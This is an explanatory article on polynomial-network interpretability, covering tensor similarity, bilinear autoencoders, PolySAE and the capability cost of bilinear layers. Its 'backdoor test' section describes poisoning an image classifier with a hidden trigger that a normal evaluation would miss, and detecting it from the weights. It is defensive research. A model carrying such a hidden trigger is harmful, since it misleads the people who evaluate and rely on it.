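For ReLU networks, checking every input is infeasible in general. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), deciding whether two networks with two hidden layers compute the same function is coNP-hard, so a fast method that works for every pair almost certainly doesn't exist. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that it is hard even to tell whether such a network has more than one linear region.

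A decomposition is much easier to check against a polynomial network than against a ReLU network. If two polynomials differ at all, they differ at almost every input, so testing a single random vector reveals the difference with probability one, apart from rounding errors. With a ReLU network, the difference can be confined to a tiny region that random inputs would probably miss. But an approximate decomposition always differs from the network somewhere, so it is more useful to measure how much they differ.

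Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues proposed tensor similarity in May 2026 to answer it. They symmetrise the two weight tensors A and B and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The inner product ⟨A, B⟩ multiplies each entry of A by the matching entry of B and adds the results, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. To see what a score of 1 means, rescale both tensors to length 1 and expand the squared distance between them:

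‖A/‖A‖ − B/‖B‖‖² = 2 − 2 · similarity

If the score is 1, the distance is zero, so A is a positive multiple of B and the first function is the same multiple of the second. For single layers the converse also holds, because the function determines the symmetrised tensor. A network whose outputs are ten times as large as another's therefore scores 1 against it. In a classifier, the larger outputs would predict the same classes with higher confidence, so one should also compare the sizes of the tensors.

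In the example, x₁² scores 0.33 against the full layer, a sign that a term is missing, while 4x₂x₃ scores 0.94. For truncated eigendecompositions, the score is the square root of the share of the squared eigenvalues that remains, here 1/9 and 8/9. The guarantee that Dooms and colleagues gave for truncating χ-nets can also be stated as a score, because an error of at most 10% of the tensor's size means a similarity of at least 0.995. But an approximation can score high and still give useless outputs on the data, as 4x₂x₃ does.

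### Comparing deep networks without the full tensor

For deep networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues calculate the inner product between two networks one layer at a time. They keep a Gram matrix G, whose entry in row k and column l is the inner product between activation k of one network and activation l of the other, with both treated as tensors over the original input.

At the input, G is the identity matrix, because each input matches only itself. Now take a hidden unit with weight vectors w and v in the first network, and one with w′ and v′ in the second. Their symmetrised inner product is

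½[(wᵀGw′)(vᵀGv′) + (wᵀGv′)(vᵀGw′)]

The two terms correspond to the two ways of matching the factors of one product with those of the other. Computing their sum for every pair of hidden units gives a table H, and multiplying by the output matrices P and P′ gives the table for the next layer, PHP′ᵀ. The diagonal entries of the top layer's table add up to ⟨A, B⟩. Comparing each network with itself in the same way gives ‖A‖ and ‖B‖. With 256 dimensions per layer, each table has only 65,536 entries, however deep the networks are.

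Like ODT, the shortcut symmetrises each layer separately, so it can fail to detect that two networks compute the same function. For example, suppose one network computes (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and another computes (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄), with the first layer multiplying the pairs in brackets. Their outputs are always equal, but they score 0. For deep networks, a score of 1 still proves that the functions are equal up to a positive factor, but a low score doesn't prove that they differ.

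### The Gaussian version

A second version of the score measures how well the outputs agree on random inputs. For two quadratic functions with symmetric interaction matrices A and B, the average product of the outputs is

E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = Σᵢⱼₖₗ Aᵢⱼ Bₖₗ E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ]

If the inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, a result called Isserlis' theorem gives the last average. It equals the number of ways to split the four indices into two pairs so that the indices within each pair are equal. Pairing i with j and k with l contributes tr(A)tr(B), where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The other two pairings each contribute ⟨A, B⟩, so

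E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = 2⟨A, B⟩ + tr(A)tr(B)

The equation expresses the behaviour on its left side using only the weights. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for polynomials of any degree. Dividing the result by the sizes of the two functions, measured with the same formula, again gives a score between −1 and 1.

The matrix of f = x₁² has a single 1, in the top left corner. The matrix of g = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ also has a 1 in both off-diagonal places.

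| | Tensor similarity | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| f with g | 1 | 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 |
| f with f | 1 | 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 |
| g with g | 3 | 2·3 + 1·1 = 7 |
| score | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 | 3/√21 ≈ 0.65 |

Multiplying the functions directly gives fg = x₁⁴ + 2x₁³x₂. The average of x₁⁴ is 3 and the other term averages zero, so the average of fg is 3, as in the table.

The two versions differ more for the functions x₁² and x₂², which have a tensor similarity of 0 but a Gaussian score of 1/3, because neither output is ever negative. The Gaussian version also correctly gives the two equal four-factor networks a score of 1. However, it pairs inputs from different branches of the tree, so the layer-by-layer calculation doesn't produce it for deep networks. Running both networks on random noise gives an estimate, which becomes less reliable as the degree of the polynomial rises.

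### Following a network through training

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested tensor similarity by comparing checkpoints, copies of a network saved at different points in training. They trained a classifier with one bilinear layer on the house-number digits 0 to 4 from SVHN, then added the digits 5 to 9 one at a time. They then removed 9 from the training data, which made the network forget it, and later put it back.

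Tensor similarity clearly separated the checkpoints that could recognize the digit 9 from those that couldn't. After the network forgot 9, it was again similar to its checkpoints from before it learned the digit. Comparing outputs or raw weights showed this much less clearly. The tensor slice for the output "9" accounted for almost all of the change.

They also trained a second classifier from a different random start, computed its tensor before and after it learned the digit 9, and subtracted the earlier tensor from the later one. The similarity between this difference and the first network's tensor fell when the first network forgot 9 and recovered when it relearned the digit. Raw weights from two training runs can't be compared this way because the hidden units have no common order.

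The second task was addition modulo 113. A network with one bilinear layer first memorised its training examples and only later learned a general solution, a delayed improvement called grokking. Tensor similarity divided the checkpoints into three groups that matched the random start, the memorising phase and the final solution.

The largest test used the two-layer language model with bilinear attention, trained on about 3.9 billion tokens from The Pile, a large text dataset. Tensor similarity divided the model's 101 checkpoints into phases with sharp transitions. The other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, although the model's ability to predict common word sequences kept changing for most of training. So tensor similarity probably detected real changes in the model, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did not identify what changed at each transition. Some of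 the differences could be in how the model handles inputs that never occur in text.

### The backdoor test

In the backdoor experiment, an SVHN classifier received further training on data that included poisoned images, which had a black diamond in the top right corner and the label 9. It then classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9. On ordinary images it still had 85% accuracy on the training set and 81% on the test set, so a normal evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

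The score used to compare detection methods is the average similarity between checkpoints from the same side of the poisoning minus the average similarity between checkpoints from opposite sides. A higher score means a clearer separation.

| What is compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| raw weights | 0.15 |
| tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| tensor similarity, slice for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
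| outputs on poisoned images | 0.62 |

Outputs on poisoned images separate the checkpoints best, but an inspector would have to know the trigger already. Tensor similarity needs no images and separates them much better than outputs on clean images do. The figure of 0.43 depends on choosing the slice for the attacked class, although an inspector could check the slices for all ten classes.

The test also requires a trusted copy of the network from before the attack. Further training on harmless data changes the weights too, so a drop in similarity is a reason to investigate but does not by itself prove a backdoor exists. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover detecting a change more thoroughly than finding the components responsible for it.

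### Is the score independent of data?

Calculating tensor similarity requires no dataset, but the score still depends on how inputs are weighted. Plain tensor similarity weights all input directions equally, while the Gaussian version averages over an explicit input distribution. For example, the functions f = x₁² and g = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ have a tensor similarity of 0.58. If x₂ typically varies ten times as much as x₁, rescaling the inputs to match lowers the score to 0.07, because the cross term dominates g. If x₂ varies a tenth as much, the score rises to 0.99.

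Only a perfect score is independent of the weighting, since functions that are equal everywhere agree under any weighting. A truncated decomposition scores exactly 1 only if the discarded part was zero, so the choice of weighting matters in the usual case. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' definition also allows weightings other than the Gaussian one, including one calculated from a dataset. If the dataset's averages replace the Gaussian ones, the score measures how closely the outputs agree on that dataset, which is the test it was meant to improve on.

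One experiment tested how much the Gaussian assumption matters by training small bilinear networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. On eight distributions, the correlation between tensor similarity and the actual similarity of outputs was above 0.9. In the ninth, the fourth number was always −10, so it was almost never the right answer. Many of the weights then had no influence on the result, and the correlation fell to 0.61. The networks had only four inputs. On six of the distributions, they got only about 40% to 50% of answers right, because a bilinear layer without biases can't distinguish x from −x.

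*Massive activations* in language models resemble that fourth number. They are extremely large values that appear in the same few dimensions of the residual stream, especially at the first token. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that models with 160 and 290 million parameters recreated them even when given a separate, protected channel for their answers.

Other measurements give mixed results on how Gaussian activations are. *RDQ* (2026) reports that 27 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B failed a statistical test for a Gaussian distribution (its list of layers that passed implies 26). *Sliding Networks* (2026) found that the residual stream of a smaller model was nearly Gaussian, but that the values before the activation function in the model's first MLP layer had a median excess kurtosis of about 55. Excess kurtosis measures how common extreme values are and is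 0 for a Gaussian. These measurements describe how values are spread within single activation vectors, whereas the Gaussian score depends on how inputs vary between examples.

The more serious problem is that real inputs occupy a small part of the space. A language model receives one of a fixed set of tokens at each position, and most random sequences of tokens are nonsense. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread, shows how much this can matter. It rewrites a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on real text raised the loss by only 0.01.

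Large weights were not always important. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to a next-token prediction favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The researchers attribute such connections to the model compressing many features into few dimensions. A similarity score based only on weights counts these connections in full, so two models could score low mainly because of connections that hardly affect their behaviour on text. This sensitivity to unusual inputs is useful for finding backdoors, but it is a drawback when judging whether a truncated decomposition explains a model's ordinary behaviour, so a test on data is needed as well.

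### Scoring the explanation's parts and its length

Even perfect agreement between functions does not show how a network computes its output. The product x₁x₂ and the difference of two squares that equals it have the same symmetrised tensor, and therefore a similarity of 1. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that also compares the parts. It describes a model as a diagram of parts and connections, together with the function that each part computes. An explanation is compositionally faithful if one can reconstruct each part's function from the explanation of that part, up to a chosen error.

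If every part of a network is reconstructed exactly, the whole is too, but small errors in the parts can accumulate. In a stack of layers that each square their input, an activation that is 1% too large becomes about 2% too large after one layer and about 3.6 times its correct value after seven.

Gauderis and colleagues note that matching a decomposition to the network part by part can't reveal a simpler structure that spans several parts. Methods that match only the network's overall behaviour can find such structure, but their components may not correspond to anything in the original network.

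Under the framework, the best of the sufficiently faithful explanations is the one with the shortest description, measured in bits. The description length is the sum of representation complexity, the bits needed to write down the parts and their connections, and interpretation complexity, the bits needed to explain to a person what the parts mean.

The worked example is a linear classifier with 64 inputs that identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. Its description uses 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection. Written as a single matrix, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. A version with a shared intermediate layer for part of the input takes 1,824. Removing the unneeded connection between that layer and the colour output shortens the description to 1,744 bits and separates the two tasks.

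By the same count, the single unit that computes x₁x₂ uses 5 weights, compared with 10 for the two squaring units. The option with fewer weights is also the one most people would find clearer.

Gauderis and colleagues prove that this total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible explanation, so lowering it doesn't guarantee that the shortest explanation gets shorter. Their second result, the parsimony criterion, is that a simplified model reduces the total exactly when it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. This follows directly from defining the total as the sum of the two.

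The guarantee that compression improves explanations assumes that the code used to measure representation gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. Someone therefore has to build knowledge of what people find easy into the code beforehand. The argument for expecting such a code to work relies on a conjecture called the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. According to the paper, the formal results don't depend on this conjecture, but if it fails for some model, compression with such a code should fail too.

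The framework has not yet been tested on a trained network. Tensor networks are a natural candidate for such a test, as Gauderis and colleagues suggest, because the error and size of a decomposition can both be calculated efficiently. The interpretation cost is harder to measure because it depends on the person reading the explanation.

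## Can quadratic features explain the activations of ordinary models?

Most current language models use SwiGLU and softmax, so their layers have no exact decomposition. Some researchers therefore leave the model unchanged and use its activations to train an autoencoder whose multiplications can be decomposed.

### What a quadratic feature can detect

A standard SAE feature measures how far an activation vector x lies along one direction, and it is active on one side of a flat boundary. A quadratic feature computes xᵀWx, where W is a symmetric matrix. The formula is the same as for one output of a bilinear layer, but W now belongs to the autoencoder and not to the model. The eigenvalues of W determine the shape of the region where the feature is high. Two dimensions are enough to see the main cases:

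| Feature | Where it exceeds 1 | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁) | to the right of x₁ = 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x₁² | on both sides of a strip | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| x₁² + x₂² | outside a circle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| x₁² − x₂² | left and right of a hyperbola's two branches | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

In more dimensions, the first region is a half-space, the strip becomes a slab between two parallel planes, and the circle and hyperbola become ellipsoids and hyperboloids. The sum of two squares is closer to an "or" of the two directions, because it is 4 at (2, 0), where the second direction is absent. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) describes the sum as a detector for both directions at once, which doesn't match the table. It correctly describes the difference as detecting the first direction without the second.

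They also prove that quadratic features are far more selective than linear ones in high dimensions. For random vectors of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions, (w·x)² exceeds ½ about 10⁵⁶ times less often than w·x does. But (w·x)² exceeds ½ only when w·x is beyond ±0.71, so the theorem applies a stricter cutoff to the quadratic feature. With the same cutoff on w·x, the quadratic feature would be active twice as often as the linear one, because it accepts both signs.

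The better argument for quadratic features is that some concepts occupy more than one direction. Suppose a model stores the seven days of the week at evenly spaced points on the unit circle in the (x₁, x₂) plane. The feature x₁² + x₂² equals 1 for every day and 0 for any vector perpendicular to that plane, so a single feature can detect all seven days. An SAE needs at least three features to reconstruct points around the circle, because its activations can't be negative.

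In practice SAEs use more features than the minimum. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and studied how they represent such curved shapes, or manifolds. The SAEs spread each shape over many partly redundant features. To represent calendar years, most SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone inspecting one of these features alone would not see the curve it belongs to. Bhalla and colleagues could group the features afterwards by which ones tend to be active together, but they call this a workaround and ask for tools that look for geometric shapes from the start.

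### Reconstructing products instead of activations

A bilinear autoencoder is one attempt at such a tool. It reconstructs the matrix X = xxᵀ, which lists the product of every pair of entries of x, rather than x itself:

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx, X̂ = Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ

The same matrices encode and decode. Each zᵢ is quadratic in x but linear in the entries of X, so the autoencoder is a linear map from X to X̂. An ordinary SAE usually has more features than its input has dimensions, so it could copy the input if nothing forced it to be sparse. A bilinear autoencoder can't copy X because it has far fewer features than X has distinct entries. For a model of width 1,024, X has 524,800 distinct entries, and Dooms and colleagues used 8,192 features, or about one for every 64 entries.

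Written out in full, the matrices Wᵢ would hold about 8.6 billion numbers. The autoencoder stores them in CP form instead:

Wᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ lⱼrⱼᵀ

Here lⱼ and rⱼ are the two input directions of hidden unit j, and Cᵢⱼ is the weight of that unit in feature i. With 16,384 hidden units, the directions have about 34 million entries in total, and C has at most 134 million.

Training also has to avoid building X̂. Expanding the squared error gives

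‖X̂ − X‖² = Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ − 2Σᵢ zᵢ² + ‖X‖²

because ⟨Wᵢ, X⟩ is just zᵢ. The inner product of two hidden units' matrices is (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ), so ordinary dot products between directions are enough to compute the loss.

The three versions differ in C. In the atomic version, each feature has one hidden unit. In the composite version, training keeps only 0.1% of the entries of C, which leaves about 16 hidden units per feature on average, though some can have many more than others. The quadratic version leaves C unrestricted, so a feature can have any rank.

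A penalty also encourages each feature to be active on few tokens. The usual penalty on the size of activations can be satisfied by making all of them smaller, which may leave some features permanently inactive. Bilinear autoencoders use a measure called Hoyer density. For a feature's activations z over n tokens, it is

(‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ − 1)/(√n − 1)

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖z‖₂ the square root of the sum of squares. The result is 0 if only one token activates the feature and 1 if all do so equally, and doubling every activation doesn't change it. The May 2026 version also learns an offset for each feature, so that "inactive" can mean a value other than zero. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, which introduced the method in October 2025, the penalty lowered the density from 0.6 to 0.2 without making the reconstruction worse.

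A feature that covers a circle doesn't fully describe a point on it. For the point at angle θ,

xxᵀ = ½ [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + ½ [[cos 2θ, sin 2θ], [sin 2θ, −cos 2θ]]

The feature x₁² + x₂² supplies only the first matrix, which is the same for every day of the week and accounts for half of the squared norm of xxᵀ. To reconstruct the rest, the autoencoder needs two more features, x₁² − x₂² and x₁x₂. An analyst can use the composite feature to identify the plane, but then has to project activations onto the feature's eigenvectors to see where each day lies.

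### What the features of Qwen 3.5 look like

Dooms and colleagues trained their autoencoders on activations from Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. Training each autoencoder used about 8 million tokens of web text and took about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. They tested every second layer, and in each one the quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by the composite version and then the atomic version. They found similar results for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, although errors were much higher for Llama, whose activations are twice as wide.

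The design nearly guarantees this order, since each version is roughly a special case of the next. Dooms and colleagues take the gap between the composite and quadratic versions as evidence that concepts spread over many more directions than their shapes require. But the gap could also reflect the number of weights, since the quadratic version has about a thousand times as many free entries in C as the composite one.

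They also compared the autoencoders with an SAE that keeps the 32 strongest features per token. Because the SAE reconstructs x rather than xxᵀ, they converted its error. If x and its reconstruction both have length 1 and the squared error between them is s, the squared error between their product matrices is 2s − ½s², so an error of 10% becomes 19.5%. After this conversion, the bilinear autoencoders did better in most layers and versions. The comparison favours the bilinear autoencoders because they were trained on exactly this objective and have no fixed limit on how many features are active at once.

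In layer 18, five eigenvectors captured most composite features well. Many features were close to one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated ones. But in the quadratic version, most features had full rank. Simple features appeared only when the researchers restricted how many hidden units each could combine, so the activations don't require the features to be simple.

An online viewer shows all 8,192 features of one composite autoencoder, which trained on eight times as much text. It plots tokens in the space of each feature's three strongest eigenvectors. Dooms and colleagues describe four patterns:

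| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| cone: tokens lie along one direction | a feature for specific years |
| cluster: separate groups in a shared space | references to the USA, with a small group for each token of "U.S." |
| interpolation: one concept lies between others | "drug", which lies between coffee, smoking and alcohol |
| subset: similar tokens with opposite signs | "in" before a time and "in" before a place |

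The subset pattern requires both positive and negative eigenvalues, as in the hyperbola. A single feature with both can separate two uses of a word, whereas a rank-one quadratic feature can have only one sign.

These examples are hand-picked. Dooms and colleagues also show six features chosen only by their position in the list, after skipping two that were active on most tokens, as about 10% of features are. Two of the six were mainly linear, and the others looked more like clusters. In the October 2025 work, which used an earlier Qwen model, the researchers inspected about 50 candidates and found nonlinear structure in roughly half. One feature they had not selected for its appearance responded to "world" and "global" on one side and to "believe" and "think" on the other. The two groups of words seem to share a subspace but not a meaning, much as with the "swim" eigenvector, which also responded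 to putting on clothes.

The plots can make shapes look more distinct than they are. The viewer's sampling weight grows with the fourth power of a token's distance from the centre, so a token twice as far out is about 16 times as likely to appear. This keeps the dense central cloud from hiding everything else, but it also thins out the tokens that might fill the gaps between clusters.

### Different features, same subspace

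If retraining gave a completely different set of features, it would be hard to say that any of them belonged to the model. Dooms and colleagues measured agreement in two ways, both from the weights alone. One score matches the features of two autoencoders one to one and measures how similar the pairs are. The other ignores individual features and compares what the two autoencoders preserve as a whole. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* defines this global score as

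2⟨A, A′⟩ / (‖A‖² + ‖A′‖²)

where A and A′ are the linear maps from X to X̂.

Between runs with different sparsity penalties, individual features agreed by only 15% to 50%, while the subspace they span agreed by more than 90% when the runs had similar sparsity. In the October 2025 paper, two runs that differed only in their random seed had a global similarity above 99%. Matched features from runs with different penalties in that paper scored 0.5 to 0.6, on a stricter scale where an autoencoder compared with itself scores only 0.65 to 0.8.

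Both results can be true because autoencoders with different features can produce the same reconstruction. For example, one autoencoder might have the features x₁², x₂² and √2x₁x₂, and another u², v² and √2uv, where u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Both reconstruct every product in the plane perfectly, so their global similarity is 1, but they share no features. More generally, rotating the whole list of features never changes X̂, just as rotating the factors of a Tucker decomposition never changes the tensor. The features therefore have to be determined by the sparsity penalty and the restrictions on C, not by reconstruction error, and we can expect the features to change if the penalty does.

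Bhalla and colleagues similarly suggest that ordinary SAEs learn different features from one run to the next because several sets of features can cover the same curve equally well. Dooms and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry less about which decomposition is true and more about which is interpretable. That is reasonable for mapping the activations, but harder to accept for someone who wants to claim that the model represents a particular concept as a unit, because the unit may depend on a training setting of the autoencoder.

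### Does the model use these shapes?

These results don't show that a quadratic feature affects what the model does. Dooms and colleagues leave causal interventions, such as removing a feature and observing the output, to future work, along with probing, which would test whether the features predict known labels. In a short summary of the 2025 method, Dooms writes that "these are early days" and that much remains to be verified.

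Intervening is harder here than with an SAE. Researchers can put an SAE's reconstruction straight back into the model, but X̂ is a matrix and usually not the outer product of any single vector with itself. Even a perfect X̂ would determine x only up to its sign, because x and −x give the same matrix.

Some evidence suggests that the shapes themselves matter. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B step by step from the average for one value of a concept to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. On tasks that depended on the concept, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports that it made fine-grained changes to the behavior of vision models using block-sparse featurizers, a rival method that splits activations into subspaces. Neither experiment used quadratic features, so they support looking for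 multidimensional concepts more than they support using quadratic features to find them.

### PolySAE: multiplying features in the decoder

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, put the multiplication at the other end of the autoencoder. Their encoder is that of an ordinary SAE, so each feature activation zᵢ still measures position along one direction. The decoder adds terms for pairs and triples of features:

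x̂ = c + Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σᵢⱼₖ zᵢzⱼzₖgᵢⱼₖ

The vector c is a bias, and λ₂ and λ₃ are learned numbers that set the strength of the extra terms. If both are zero, the result is an ordinary SAE. When features i and j are active together, the decoder adds the vector bᵢⱼ to the reconstruction.

The motivating example is the word "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can add a "star" direction to a "coffee" direction, but the sum is the same whether the text is about the company or about coffee under the stars. To distinguish the two, the SAE needs a separate feature for Starbucks, which hides the connection to "star" and "coffee".

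For GPT-2 Small, with 16,384 features and a width of 768, the pair vectors alone would take about 206 billion numbers. PolySAE gives each feature a short list uᵢ of 64 numbers and computes

bᵢⱼ = C₂(uᵢ ⊙ uⱼ), gᵢⱼₖ = C₃(uᵢ ⊙ uⱼ ⊙ uₖ)

where C₂ and C₃ are shared matrices. This is a CP decomposition with 64 terms. The quadratic part is in fact a bilinear layer with W = V that reads features instead of activations. Suppose "star" has the list (1, 1) and "coffee" has (1, −1), and C₂ writes the first entry along a "brand" direction and subtracts the second. With strengths s and t, the decoder adds

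(s + t)² − (s − t)² = 4st

along that direction, which is zero unless both features are active.

The lists also form part of the ordinary linear decoder, so PolySAE adds only about 690,000 parameters to an SAE with 25 million, or roughly 3%. Training on GPT-2 Small took 108 minutes instead of 90.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three methods of enforcing sparsity. For the probing test, they took the single feature that best separated two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and trained a simple classifier on it. The classifier's F1 score combines the fraction of a class that it detects with the fraction of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 100%. The table shows the results for SAEs that keep the 64 strongest features per token.

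| Model | Error, SAE | Error, PolySAE | F1, SAE | F1, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.52 | 0.55 | 67.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 | 0.04 | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 75.9% | 81.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59 | 1.65 | 67.7% | 68.4% |

F1 rose by an average of about eight percentage points across the 12 combinations. Gemma, the largest model, gained the least, at about three points. The language models performed almost equally well with either reconstruction in place of their own activations.

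PolySAE's reconstruction errors are hard to reconcile with the theory behind it. If activations contained components that appear only when features combine, a decoder that can represent them should reconstruct better. PolySAE's error was higher in seven of the 12 combinations, lower in three and equal in two. The interaction terms may still have made individual features cleaner, which would explain the probing gains. But all the ablation experiments on GPT-2 kept these terms, so they don't separate the terms' effect from that of the new way of building the linear decoder.

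### Do PolySAE's interaction terms mean anything?

Koromilas and colleagues first checked whether the strength of the interaction between two features merely reflects how often they occur together. Interaction strength had a correlation of 0.06 with co-occurrence, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of features in an ordinary SAE. The high correlation for covariance is unsurprising, because covariance measures how features vary together. The low correlation for interaction strength rules out co-occurrence as the explanation, but the correlation would also be near zero if the interaction weights were random.

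Their examples are more suggestive. "Star" and "coffee" interact strongly and are both active at "Starbucks", the suffix "-ers" combines with "administration" at "Administrators", and "business" combines with "man" at "businessman". To see how typical these examples are, they had GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 of the 292,361 pairs with a non-negligible interaction. They gave it the words that most activate each feature and sentences in which both were active, and it scored how well each sentence matched the combined concept. About 12% of pairs scored above 0.9. However, sentences that activate both features will often match the combined concept whatever the decoder does with the pair. Rating pairs with no interaction would have shown how much of the 12% to attribute to the interaction terms.

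The steering experiment is causal, but it tests single features rather than their interaction. For 27 combined concepts, the researchers added the two features' linear directions, aᵢ + aⱼ, to GPT-2's activations, left out the interaction term bᵢⱼ, and measured how highly the model ranked the target word. PolySAE's directions beat the SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. With "Canada" and "oil", for example, PolySAE's directions led the model to complete a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL", while the SAE's led to "Trans Mountain". The result is evidence that PolySAE learns better single features. Adding bᵢⱼ alone would test the interaction.

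### Three meanings of "interaction"

In a bilinear autoencoder, an interaction is a product of two coordinates of one activation vector. It helps define the region where a feature is high, so it describes what a concept looks like in activation space. In PolySAE, an interaction is a product of two already separate features. It changes the vector the decoder produces, so it describes how concepts combine to form an activation. Both autoencoders learn from recorded activations, which the model may have produced without computing either kind of product.

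In the "not good" circuit, for example, a bilinear layer multiplies a negation feature by a feature for something bad. Before that layer, the two features can simply add in the residual stream. PolySAE would then correctly find no interaction between them there, because the interaction is in the bilinear layer's weights.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) measures a third kind, in the model's behaviour. It removes features separately and in groups, and tests whether the separate effects add up to the joint effect. They may not, even when the decoder is linear, because later layers can make one feature strengthen or suppress the effect of another. For an ordinary model, researchers have to measure this prompt by prompt.

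## How much capability do decomposable architectures give up?

A network trained without activation functions or softmax needs no approximation before decomposition, but it may perform worse than an ordinary one. How much worse depends on what the comparison holds equal. For example, a bilinear layer might need more training data than a SwiGLU layer but take less time per training step. Two networks can also differ in their number of weights, or use settings tuned for only one of them.

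### Bilinear MLPs with ordinary attention

Later work on bilinear layers still relies on a comparison that Shazeer published in 2020. Shazeer trained transformers to fill in missing stretches of web text, using the same data and training settings and changing only the MLP layers. Gated layers have three weight matrices and ordinary ones have two, so Shazeer gave the gated layers 2,048 hidden units instead of 3,072 to keep the number of weights and the amount of computation equal. (Sharkey estimated these models at 120 million parameters, but the dimensions Shazeer gives imply about 200 million in the layers alone.) The table shows the loss on new text.

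| MLP layer | 65,536 steps | 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| GELU, no gate | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| sigmoid gate (the original GLU) | 1.982 | 1.663 |
| bilinear | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| ReLU gate (ReGLU) | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| Swish gate (SwiGLU) | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GELU gate (GEGLU) | 1.942 | 1.633 |

The bilinear layer beat every ungated layer and even the original GLU. It kept about 70% of SwiGLU's advantage over ReLU, so most of that advantage seems to come from the multiplication rather than the activation function. The bilinear model's final loss was 0.012 higher than SwiGLU's, which means it gave the correct token a probability about 1.2% lower on average. Shazeer trained four models of each kind for the shorter period, and their losses had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.010. The longer runs had only one model of each kind, so small differences between them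 could be due to chance.

Shazeer also fine-tuned the models on language-understanding tasks. The bilinear model scored slightly below SwiGLU on the task collections GLUE (83.8 against 84.4) and SuperGLUE (73.8 against 74.6). The two were nearly equal on the question-answering dataset SQuAD. Shazeer called these results noisy.

Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison on TinyStories, using six-layer models with about 30 million parameters. The three layer types they compared were all gated, so they had the same number of weights.

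| Held equal | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

When both models trained on the same amount of data, SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes. When they trained for the same amount of time, the difference almost disappeared, because computing the activation function slowed each SwiGLU step. Pearce and colleagues note that a more efficient implementation might change this. Fused kernels, for instance, combine several operations into one GPU program, so the activation function adds almost no time. Anyone training a large model would probably use them, so the equal-data result is the safer guide. Pearce and colleagues say the pattern held at every model size they tried, but they give losses for only one.

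Both gaps are smaller than the 0.05 that remained after fine-tuning TinyLlama to remove the gate's activation function. Leaving out the activation function from the start may therefore sacrifice less capability than removing it later, although the models are too different for a firm conclusion.

Some polynomial layers can give up more capability than this. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) describes a model that, to speed up computation, used a polynomial in place of SiLU (the standard Swish function) throughout 100 billion tokens of pre-training. Its final training loss was 2.705, compared with 2.626 for the original, a gap about five times as large as the one on TinyStories. The result comes from a single pair of runs, and this polynomial imitates the activation function, whereas a bilinear layer leaves it out.

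### Replacing softmax as well

These models all kept their usual attention, so at most their MLP layers have exact weight tensors. In January 2026, Logan Riggs tested bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention together in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*. Riggs trained four models with about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with softmax or bilinear attention. Riggs compared how many batches each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0.

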